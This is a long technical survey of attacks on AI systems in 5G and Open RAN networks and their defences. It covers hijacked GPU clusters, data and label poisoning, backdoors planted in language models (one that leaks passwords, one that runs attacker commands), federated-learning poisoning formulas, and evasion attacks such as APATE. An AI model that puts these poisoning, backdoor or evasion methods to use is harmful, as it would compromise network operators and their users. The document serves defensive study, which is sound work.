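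The researchers took over the host using the detected errors only when the IOMMU was off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu Linux, but the silent error let them do so even when it was on. Using ECC and an IOMMU together therefore blocked every route they demonstrated except the rarest.

They showed this on one card that a single user controlled. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the Blackwell cards intended for AI-RAN sites. If it did, a customer running video analysis could take control of the radio software on the same server.

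#### Easier ways in

An attacker may be able to use a malicious model file instead of a memory fault. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes model files that run hidden code when loaded. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and similar files were still appearing there a year later.

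This matters for Open RAN because an operator may install xApps and models from several suppliers. A file format that can hold only numbers cannot carry hidden code, though the weights may still contain a backdoor.

### Hijacked computing clusters

In the ShadowRay campaigns, criminals took over AI computing clusters through Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI jobs over a group of machines. Ray's developers intended it for closed networks, so its interface accepts jobs without a password. If a cluster's owner exposes that interface to the internet, anyone can run a program on the cluster. The developers dispute that this is a flaw, and installing a newer version does not remove it.

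Oligo, a security company, reported the first campaign in March 2024, after observing attacks from late 2023. It found that attackers had compromised thousands of servers, mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing passwords and data.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes.

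On one cluster with Nvidia A100 GPUs, the mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. An operator who relied on the dashboard would have thought the GPUs were idle, so it is safer to also check the usage reported by the GPU driver.

Deleting the attackers' account and files did not stop them for long. GitLab, a site for sharing code, deleted their account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were using its competitor GitHub. When GitHub removed their files on 17 November, they opened a new collection the same day.

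The report's largest figure, more than 230,000, is the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet. It includes researchers' decoys, and Oligo confirmed only that attackers had compromised some of the rest. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but it published samples of the attackers' code and job records as evidence.

The report does not identify a mobile operator among the victims. An operator that trains its models on an exposed cluster would face the same risk, and an intruder could alter the models as well as use the processors.

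### Making a model do another task

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker uses someone else's model for a different task without changing the model's weights or the chip it runs on. Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced the method in 2018. They took image classifiers trained to recognise animals and objects and made them count squares.

They placed a small picture of the squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a fixed pattern. They also gave the model's answers new meanings, so that "tench", a kind of fish, stood for one square and "goldfish" for two. If x is the small picture, P the border pattern, f the model and h the list of new meanings, the answer is

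h(f(x + P))

Training adjusts P the way it normally adjusts weights, while f stays fixed. The reprogrammed classifiers counted squares almost perfectly and recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits. Networks with random weights did much worse, which suggests the method depends on what the model has already learned.

An attacker could use this to get free work from a paid service. Weight checksums and signature checks would not detect this, because the model and chip are unchanged.

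Later researchers mostly put the idea to legitimate use. In 2020 Yun-Yun Tsai, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho reprogrammed models to classify medical images with few training examples, using only the models' inputs and outputs. In 2021 Yang Zheng and colleagues found that the method works better on models with many inputs. A handover model that reads a dozen measurements would therefore be a poor target. An attacker would also gain far more computing power by hijacking a cluster than by reprogramming such a model.

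### Defences from start-up to shared use

Protection begins with secure boot, in which the processor starts by running a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then does the same for the one after it. The accelerator's firmware and any FPGA bitstream should go through the same checks before the operator loads a model.

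Remote attestation lets another computer confirm what the machine loaded. As each piece loads, a security chip updates a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the piece)

Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value. The security chip signs that value together with a random number from the other computer, so an attacker cannot replay an old answer. A network controller could refuse to send a model to a base station whose value is not on the approved list.

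Attestation covers only what the machine loaded. It would not detect GPUBreach, which changes memory after loading, and a bitstream from a compromised build tool would pass if the operator had approved that file. After start-up, the operator has to rely on isolation between customers or give the radio software its own GPU.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026) is a specification for AI computers in data centres and at network sites. It distinguishes between required and recommended functions.

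| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | Required |
| Disabling external debug ports after manufacture | Required |
| Separating customers who share an accelerator, with a limit on each one's use | Required |
| Separating them in hardware instead of software | Recommended |
| Checking a model's integrity before inference | Recommended |
| Decrypting a model only on a chosen accelerator | Recommended |
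| Remote attestation | Described in an example and in non-binding annexes |

A platform could therefore meet the requirements without checking the model it runs. An operator buying AI-RAN servers would benefit from requiring the model check and attestation in the contract.

Tying a model to one accelerator requires a key that an attacker cannot copy to another chip. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) reviews methods that derive such a key from tiny manufacturing differences. When a chip's SRAM powers on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip. A chip can derive its key from this pattern at each start, so it does not have to store the key while the power is off.

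Some cells produce different values as temperature, voltage or age changes, so the chip must correct those errors to get the same key each time. This could matter in a roadside cabinet, where the equipment may face summer heat and winter frost for many years. The survey deals mainly with small connected devices, so it is more relevant to home routers and sensors than to GPU servers. Binding a model to a chip prevents a thief from running a copied file on another machine, but it does not stop an intruder who already controls the machine containing that chip.

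## Corrupting training data and labels

Secure boot and signatures confirm that a chip is running the model the operator approved, but that model may have learned from poisoned data. In the handover example, the model learned its load weight of −1.0 from records of past handovers in which phones did badly in crowded cells. If an attacker changes enough of those records to show good results, training produces a weight closer to zero.

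### Who can write to the training data

Much of the data comes from the network's own logs. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) describes the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), a component of the 5G core that collects data from other core functions and from management systems, and can train models on that data. Base stations contribute KPMs, many of which are derived from measurements made by phones.

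Nobody can label millions of handovers by hand, so software labels most of them. A rule might mark a handover as successful if the connection lasts another ten seconds. This lets outsiders influence the labels without breaking into any system. Someone with many phones could disconnect each one just after it moves to cell B, and the software would label those handovers as failures.

| Source | Example | Who could corrupt it |
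|---|---|---|
| Equipment logs | Load and throughput of each cell | An insider, or an intruder in the management system |
| User devices | Signal strength reported by a phone | The owner of a modified phone |
| Automatic labels | A handover marked as failed | Anyone who can cause the event the rule looks for, or edit the rule |
| Partner networks and suppliers | Labelled attack traffic, or updates to a shared model | The partner, or an intruder in its systems |

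Open RAN's interfaces are another point of attack. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) note that existing implementations are incomplete, and they assume that an attacker can use the interfaces to add or alter training samples.

### Flipping labels

A label-flipping attack changes the labels in the training data but not the measurements. Suppose 100 past connections have identical measurements, and 60 of them were attacks. A well-trained intrusion detector estimates a 0.6 probability of attack for any connection like these and raises an alarm, because this exceeds the 0.5 threshold.

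Now suppose that random errors flip 30% of all labels, in both directions. Of the 60 attacks, 42 keep their label, and 12 of the 40 harmless connections become "attacks". That makes 54 out of 100, so the detector still raises an alarm. If p is the true probability of an attack and e is the share of labels flipped, the share labelled as attacks is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

If e is below 0.5, this is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so random flips do not change the ideal decision.

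An attacker who relabels only the attacks does more harm. If 30% of the 60 attacks become "harmless", only 42 of the 100 connections still count as attacks, and the detector stays silent. With a share r of attacks relabelled, the share labelled as attacks is p(1 − r), so an ideal detector raises an alarm only when

p > 0.5 / (1 − r)

For r = 0.3, the threshold is 0.71. For r = 0.5, it is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the detector never raises an alarm.

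These formulas assume unlimited data and a model that learns the exact share of labels for every kind of traffic. In practice, random flips can mislabel most examples of a rare attack. If the attack appears only three times in the data, flipping 30% of labels at random has a 22% chance of mislabelling at least two of them. A real model also uses the same weights for many kinds of traffic, so wrong labels for one kind can change its decisions about another. Attackers can exploit this by choosing which labels to flip. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) shows that flipping only 5% of labels, if they are carefully chosen, can lower accuracy or make training unstable.

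### What label flipping did in tests

In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) relabelled attacks as harmless in CICIDS2017, a widely used public collection of network traffic. Their detector was a classifier designed for a quantum computer, with only 24 adjustable numbers. It still caught every attack in the test when 5% or 10% of attacks were relabelled, but missed 38.7% of them when 15% were relabelled.

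The formula predicts a much smaller change, since relabelling 15% raises the ideal threshold only from 0.5 to 0.59. At 15%, all five training runs had nearly the same poor accuracy, while at the lower rates their accuracy varied widely. A larger detector might not fail so abruptly, but the result shows that an operator cannot assume that damage will grow gradually as poisoning increases.

The damage also depends on the type of model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on pictures of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, by 7 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than 1 point.

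Overall accuracy can hide the damage when the attacker targets a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a classifier identified vehicles by sound, and trucks made up about 3% of its examples. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of all labels, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Relabelling about one in six trucks, as here, would raise the ideal threshold only to 0.6. This model therefore also did much worse than the formula predicts.

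If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying every example in it lowers overall accuracy by at most β. For example, if an attack accounts for 0.1% of test traffic, an intrusion detector that misses every instance of it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An operator should therefore measure the detection rate for each type of attack.

### Planting a backdoor through the data

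An attacker who can write to the training data can plant a backdoor without flipping bits in a finished model or adding circuits to a chip, the methods described earlier. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples and gives them a chosen label. Because the trigger reliably predicts this label, the model learns to give it a large weight. Examples without the trigger still have correct labels, so accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high.

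Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, on a detector that learns new attacks in stages. To avoid forgetting old attacks, the detector stores 1% to 10% of past examples and mixes them into each new round of training. The attacker can edit these stored examples but not the model. The trigger was a particular pattern of delays between packets, which an attacker can later reproduce just by pacing the traffic.

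The poisoned detector's overall accuracy was 99.9% with the smallest store and 97.8% with the largest. In six of nine estimates, it let through 95% to 100% of the attack traffic that carried the trigger. The other three estimates were above 100%, which is impossible, because the calculation also counted unrelated errors, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The same team also gave every stored example a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 0.5%, but the detector did equally badly with no store. Normal traffic appeared in only the first of the four training stages, so later training erased what the detector had learned about it. In a separate test with normal traffic in every stage, which is closer to a working network, a detector with no store ended at 77% accuracy. Wrong labels would probably do less damage under those conditions too, although the team did not test this.

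A trigger can also be part of a radio signal. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) simulates a model that recognises which of 11 methods a transmitter uses to encode data. A transmitter's power amplifier cuts off any part of the signal above a certain strength. The attacker raises parts of the signal just below this limit so that the amplifier distorts them, and the distortion becomes the trigger.

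Poisoning 5% of the signals made the attack succeed about 95% of the time, and accuracy on normal signals stayed within about 2% of the clean model's. Two older attacks had to poison 12% and 15% of the signals to reach the same success rate. The detectors Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which also missed HAMLOCK, missed this backdoor. So did activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in a model's internal values. The attacker does not have to edit stored signals, but the simulation also changed the labels of the distorted signals, so a real attacker would need some influence over labelling.

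### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contradicted, for language models, researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. That assumption implied that models with very large training sets would be hard to poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the experiment jointly, training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random words.

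With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

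Later work supports counting poisoned examples instead of percentages, but not using 250 as a general figure. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to send out a user's passwords when the system date reached 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. It often took hold with about 1,000 or more.

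Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor made the model run a command that downloaded and started an attacker's program. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the data) and a trigger that occurs in ordinary file names, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on only 10.5%. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so on 1.4%, based on a single training run.

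Training on clean data removes some backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that it completely removed a simple backdoor from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that some poisoned examples had no effect alone but created a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The model learned from the clean examples that the trigger made the difference.

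The percentage of poisoned data does matter when the poisoning makes a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the general loss of quality in language models grows roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

None of these studies used a handover or scheduling model, which would be far smaller and take a few numbers as input instead of text. Operators still have reason to check how many records one outsider can contribute, because a single busy phone could probably generate 250 handovers within weeks.

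### Federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it on local data and sends back the changes to the weights, called an update. The server combines the updates and starts another round (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, 2023). *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to do this inside the 5G core, with small analytics units in the network functions and a central one that combines their models.

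The usual way to combine updates is to average them. If K participants send changes Δ₁ to Δ_K for a weight w, the new weight is

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

The server never sees the data, so a participant can send any numbers. Suppose five operators share the handover model and four of them send changes of −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.01 for the load weight. The fifth wants to raise that weight from −1.0 to 0 and sends 5.02. The changes add up to 5.0, so the average is 1.0 and the attack succeeds in one round. In general, with K participants, an attacker who wants an average change of T sends K × T minus the sum of the other updates. An attacker who doesn't know that sum can send K × T, because honest updates are usually small once the model is nearly trained.

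A more robust server takes the median, the middle value when the changes are in order:

w + median(Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δ_K)

It does this separately for every weight. Here the median is 0, so the load weight stays at −1.0. The attacker can still shift the weight slightly in every round by sending a value within the honest range. If attackers control more than half of the participants, they control the median.

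#### Tests on network tasks

A participant that mislabels its own data but doesn't scale up its update may do little harm. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients training an intrusion detector flipped up to 60% of its labels. The combined detector's accuracy held steady, while the accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The server could spot the attacker by testing each model on shared data before combining them. This check would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy high.

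Larger groups of attackers do succeed. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), vehicles jointly train a model to detect anomalies. When the attacker flipped every label at the 70 most accurate nodes, average accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

Robust rules also have limits. Krum, a well-known alternative to averaging, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. In the intrusion-detection tests of *WeiDetect* (2025), a detector trained with Krum recognised 83% to 86% of the targeted attack type when 10% to 20% of the attacker's samples were poisoned, but only about 14% when half were. *KeTS* (2025) found that defences that compare participants' updates become much weaker as the number of attackers rises, because malicious updates start to look normal.

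An attacker may not need to compromise any real participant. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), fake base stations joined the training of a model that forecasts mobile traffic. The fake stations could corrupt the forecasts under several leading aggregation rules in tests with real data from Milan. Operators should therefore verify every base station's identity before accepting its updates, whichever aggregation rule they use.

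### Honest updates that look malicious

Suppose the fifth operator in the example is honest but serves a stadium, where crowding matters much more, and sends a change of −0.5 for the load weight. Averaging the five changes gives −0.104, so the shared model partly reflects conditions at the stadium. Taking the median gives −0.01, which leaves the stadium with almost no influence in any round.

The same could happen to the only operator that has seen a new kind of attack. In the *BRFID* test, each client held different types of attack traffic, so even honest clients' updates could differ. A possible compromise is to use the median for the shared model and let each site adapt its copy to local data, but a poisoned site would then keep its own errors.

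Filters for stored data have a similar problem. Losada and colleagues describe filters that remove examples that are far from the centre of their class or have different labels from similar examples. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of those but also removes 1% of the clean ones. It removes 900 poisoned records and 9,990 clean ones, and leaves 100 poisoned records in the data. Many of the clean records it removes would come from festivals, storms or equipment faults, when good decisions about the network matter most. Setting suspicious records aside and having an engineer check a sample is safer than deleting them automatically.

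Filters can also miss well-made poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues showed that an example may look harmless on its own and still help create a backdoor, so an operator should test the trained model as well as filter the data.

### Tracing and separating sources

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. An operator can have each base station sign its logs, keep the original labels alongside any corrections, and store a hash of every training set. If a supplier later turns out to be malicious, engineers can remove its records and retrain the model without discarding the rest of the data. A signature proves which device sent a report, but a modified phone can still sign false measurements.

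Provenance also makes it possible to limit how many records each phone or partner contributes, which matters if a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. An attacker with many phones or fake accounts could get around the limit, but would need more resources to do so.

The operator also needs a test set that outsiders cannot write to. Ajmal and colleagues flipped labels before setting aside the data used to choose the best model, so that data had corrupted labels too. A small set that engineers have checked by hand, with enough examples of each rare attack, would avoid this.

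Losada and colleagues tested Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that does not need to identify suspicious records. It uses a hash to divide the data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. If 15 models vote 11 to 4 for cell B, adding three poisoned records can change at most three votes, so B still wins by at least 8 to 7. In a test on images with 20% of the data poisoned, using 15 groups kept accuracy above 80% but did not stop every targeted error. Using more groups lowered accuracy because each model had less training data.

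If records were grouped at random, 250 poisoned records would probably reach all 15 models. An operator that knows where its data came from could instead put all the records from one phone or partner in the same group, so each source affects only one vote. The stadium's records would stay in the training data, but the other models could still outvote the one trained on them.

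## Falsifying the measurements and signals a running model reads

A model trained on clean data can still make a bad decision if someone gives it false measurements, such as the report that put crowded cell A's load at 0.4. Researchers use the term evasion for altering a live input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Unlike someone who poisons the training data, the attacker has to keep supplying false inputs.

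*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces live data from raw radio samples to the KPMs that xApps read. False data can enter this path in three ways. A transmitter can alter the radio signal before a phone measures it. The owner of a phone or cell can make it report false figures. A malicious xApp can rewrite the figures in the database it shares with other applications on the controller.

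### False reports about a shared frequency

Suppose a network shares a frequency band with a radar and must stop transmitting whenever the radar is active. Five sensors listen for the radar, and each detects it with probability 0.9. The network treats the band as occupied if at least three sensors report a signal. If the sensors make errors independently, the majority detects the radar with probability

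10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.991

An attacker then takes over two sensors and makes them always report silence. The other three must now all detect the radar to form a majority, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The network would transmit over an active radar 27% of the time instead of 1%.

An attacker who wants to keep the network off the band can make compromised sensors always report a signal. Suppose five sensors vote by majority, and each honest sensor gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods. If all five are honest, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of quiet periods. If two always report a signal, one false alarm from the other three is enough for a majority, and the rate rises to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

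Lowering the threshold to two reports would restore detection to 97.2% when two sensors always report silence. But two sensors that always report a signal could then keep the network off the band permanently.

A better defence is to compare each sensor's past reports with the majority's. An honest sensor misses the radar one time in ten, so a sensor that never reports it soon stands out. A more careful attacker might suppress only half the detections. Each compromised sensor would then report the radar 45% of the time, and the majority would still detect it 90.4% of the time. The attacker must therefore do less damage to stay hidden. The comparison can also flag an honest sensor, for example one behind a hill that blocks the radar.

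### Changing an input just enough

Most attacks on neural networks look for a small change that alters the model's output. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, state the attacker's problem as finding

x′ = x + δ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the list of inputs, f the model, δ the change and ‖δ‖ its size. The attacker sets ε, the largest change allowed, low enough to avoid notice. A targeted attack replaces the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) with f(x′) = t, where t is the answer the attacker wants.

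In the handover example, cell A scores 0.3 and cell B scores 0.6. Suppose an attacker can change each of A's inputs by at most ε. The score is 1.5 × signal − 1.0 × load, so the best attack raises A's signal by ε and lowers its load by ε, which adds 2.5ε to its score. Any ε above 0.12 puts A's score above B's. With ε = 0.13, A's signal becomes 0.93, its load becomes 0.77 and its score becomes 0.625, so the phone stays in A.

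This calculation is a simple case of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a neural network, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each input and moves every input by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds ε. It usually finds more damaging changes but takes longer.

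An attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift a weighted sum by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the possible shift tends to grow with the number of inputs. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a wrong answer. To fool a model that reads a dozen KPMs, an attacker usually has to change each one by more. Results on images of radio signals may therefore overstate the risk to such a model.

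Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who can only observe inputs and outputs can train a copy, called a surrogate, and compute the gradient on that. A change that fools the surrogate often fools the original too.

Query-only attacks need only the model's answers. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from an input that already produces the answer the attacker wants and moves it towards the true measurements until the answer is about to change. It then tests small random variations to choose the next direction. This can take many queries, which a network may detect or limit.

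A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on most inputs. To build it, the attacker goes through recorded inputs one by one. Whenever the current change fails, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then trims the total to stay within ε. The attacker does this in advance, so the attack itself only requires adding the finished perturbation to each input.

### Limits that a network imposes

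An attacker can rarely change every input. Cell A's owner controls the load the cell reports, but phones measure its signal strength. With the signal fixed at 0.8, the owner would have to cut the reported load from 0.9 to below 0.6 to keep the phone connected to Cell A.

A controller can also restrict the attack by rejecting values outside the valid range, such as a load below 0% or above 100%. In one test by Gajjar and colleagues, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate of a targeted attack from 1.7% to zero. They think the rate fell because the software had cut off values outside the permitted range.

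Timing limits attacks more strictly on the faster controller, where an xApp has at most a second to respond. Gajjar and colleagues needed 1.4 seconds to compute one FGSM change with MobileNet, a small surrogate, and 4 seconds with DenseNet, a larger one. The attack therefore missed 64.5% of the inputs with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet. A universal perturbation avoids this delay.

A radio attacker also has limited transmit power and little control over how walls and distance change the signal on its way to the victim. The transmission has to arrive at the right time and on the right frequency.

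### False reports from phones and cells

*KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) studies false measurements that reach the controller from a compromised base station or from someone who alters reports on the E2 interface. It describes a simple xApp that gives a phone extra blocks of radio capacity in proportion to its throughput shortfall. If the xApp gives one block for every 2 megabits per second, a false shortfall of 10 megabits per second gets the phone five extra blocks, which other phones may then lack.

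They tested detection on a commercial emulator, which generated reports from 50 phones and three base stations for three hours. For some phones, they replaced the true figures with random ones whose average and spread were 20% to 50% higher. A neural network that reads sequences of reports detected between 62% and 99% of the false figures. It did better with longer sequences and larger changes.

The team also assessed the harm such reports could do and rated traffic steering and energy saving as the most serious cases, since a controller acting on false data could move many phones to unsuitable cells or switch off cells in use. They did not run these applications on the false data, so the experiment shows how well the detector works but not how much damage the attack would do to the network.

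#### APATE: a cell that attracts too many phones

In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) measured an effect on traffic steering. They assumed that several companies run cells in one network and that a customer's home operator pays whichever company serves the phone. A dishonest company could earn more by making its cell look better than it is. In a network with a single operator, an attacker who had compromised a cell's supply chain could also make the cell look better than it is.

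In the system they attacked, one xApp looks for phones with unusually poor service. Another forecasts the quality each phone would get from nearby cells, and a third uses the forecasts to choose a cell. The attack, called APATE, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate of the forecasting model.
2. HopSkipJump searches for small changes to the cell's KPMs that move the forecast into a better category, such as from "average" to "good".
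3. The cell reports the altered KPMs, and the controller sends it more phones.

The team connected a radio network simulator to working Open RAN controller software. Six simulated cells served 50 phones that moved at random. When one cell reported false data, its average number of phones rose from 4.27 to 10.61, while the average at another cell fell from 14.34 to 8.21. The attacking cell served about 2.5 times as many phones as before, which is an increase of 148.5%, although the paper's abstract calls the allocation "248.5% greater".

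When two cells reported false measurements, one went from serving 8.97 phones to 13.83 and the other from 4.56 to 11.21. The results do not include the speeds that users received, so the harm to customers is uncertain. A lightly used cell might serve some of the extra phones well.

#### What a signature proves

A base station can prove its identity with a digital certificate and protect its reports on the way to the controller. This prevents an outsider from impersonating the station or changing its figures in transit, which is one of the two attack routes described in *KPI Poisoning*.

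A signature check does not stop APATE, because the cell sending false reports is a genuine member of the network and signs with its own valid key. The check does not use the cell's true load, so signed reports of 0.4 and 0.9 both pass. Even an uncompromised phone can sign a wrong figure if an attacker altered the signal it measured.

Authentication still helps when a legitimate device sends false figures, because it ties each report to its sender. If the operator later finds that the figures were false, it knows which device to block.

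#### Comparing cells with one another

To detect a false measurement, the operator needs other evidence about the same facts. If cell A reports a load of 0.4 while its phones get very low throughput, at least one of the figures may be wrong. Most phones that leave one cell should also appear in another, so the operator can check a cell's reports against those of its neighbours, which an attacker who controls only that cell cannot change.

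Aizikovich and colleagues built this idea into MARRS, a detector based on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal reports rebuilds unusual ones poorly, so MARRS raises an alarm when the error is large. MARRS combines a compressed version of each cell's recent reports with the average for the other cells.

The detector was right 91.7% of the time when it used only a cell's own reports, and 96.6% when it also used the average figures from other cells. The full design was right 99.2% of the time. It caught every attack in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct.

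False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. The published figures imply that about 18% of the test data was malicious and that about 1% of honest reports set off an alarm. If only one report in a thousand were malicious, there would be about ten false alarms for each real one. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row removed the false alarms in the test, but the detector then missed some malicious reports.

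The training data also has to be free of falsified figures. If a cell reported false figures from its first day, the detector would learn to treat them as normal.

#### The poisoning detector of December 2025

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues later turned their detector from *KPI Poisoning* into an xApp. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (2025), they ran it on a working controller connected to an emulated radio network. The xApp collects each phone's reports every second, checks them against recent ones and stores those that pass so other applications can read them.

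It detected 98.0% to 99.4% of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of honest ones. With 500 phones reporting once a second, even the lower false-alarm rate would produce 4,320 false alarms a day. Dropping one honest record does little harm when the next arrives a second later, but the operator would need to group the alarms before passing them to engineers.

The detector and a filter for malicious messages together delayed the data by about 7 milliseconds with 50 phones and 77 milliseconds with 500. An application that acts once a second can tolerate that delay, but one with a 10-millisecond deadline cannot. The design lets the operator give such applications direct access to unchecked reports, but they then lose this protection.

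The false figures were again random, with the average and spread raised by 20% to 50%. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector could miss slow, subtle changes. An attack such as APATE, which is designed to find small changes, would be a harder test.

### Rewriting the controller's shared database

A malicious xApp can alter figures in the shared database after they have passed every check on arrival. The connection's encryption protects a report only until it reaches the controller, so an application that reads the report later has no proof that its figures are unchanged.

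Gajjar and colleagues tested this on an xApp that detects jamming, the deliberate transmission of interference. The xApp reads spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's strength varies with time and frequency. When it detects jamming, the base station changes how it encodes data to reduce errors. The attacker's xApp can read and write the database and read the victim's outputs, but the attacker does not know the victim's design or weights.

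The base station, phone and jammer were real software-defined radios. The attacker observed how the victim model classified 3,000 spectrograms and trained surrogate models on the results. The best surrogate, DenseNet, matched the victim's classifications 99.6% of the time.

A large universal perturbation from this surrogate (ε = 0.5) reduced the victim's accuracy to 37.3%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was still 98.8%. In an attack on the live system with a universal perturbation from MobileNet, the xApp failed to recognise the jamming, and the connection had more errors and lower throughput.

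The experiment used real radios, but the attacker changed the spectrograms inside the controller, not the signals in the air, so it provides little evidence of what someone with only a transmitter could do.

#### Switching off cells at busy times

The same team attacked an rApp, an application that runs on the slower controller. When traffic is low, this rApp saves power by switching off cells that add capacity. The attacker wanted it to switch them off at busy times.

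At ε = 0.5, a universal perturbation made the model give the attacker's chosen answer in up to 68.8% of attempts when the attacker had no access to its weights, and in 78.6% when the attacker did. At ε = 0.1, the attack using the same surrogate as the 68.8% result succeeded in only 14.6% of attempts.

The researchers then used a commercial emulator to simulate three large cells and six smaller ones that add capacity. Switching off two of the six during busy hours moved their users to an overloaded large cell, and throughput fell sharply. Speed matters less here because an rApp has more time to respond than an xApp. But computing 500 separate changes with PGD took almost 30 minutes, while applying the universal perturbation took almost no time.

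#### Look-alike characters that crash a detector

An attacker can also change text in the database. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced letters in message names with similar-looking characters from other alphabets. For example, the Latin "C" and the Cyrillic "С" look the same to a person, but a computer stores them as different numbers.

The target was a detector for attacks that abuse the signalling between phones and the network. It had learned a fixed set of message names and could not encode a new one. The team trained ten versions of it and tested them on recorded messages from real phones and a network emulator. The experiment needed only five altered messages because all ten versions crashed on the first one they reached. An attacker could crash the detector this way before starting another attack.

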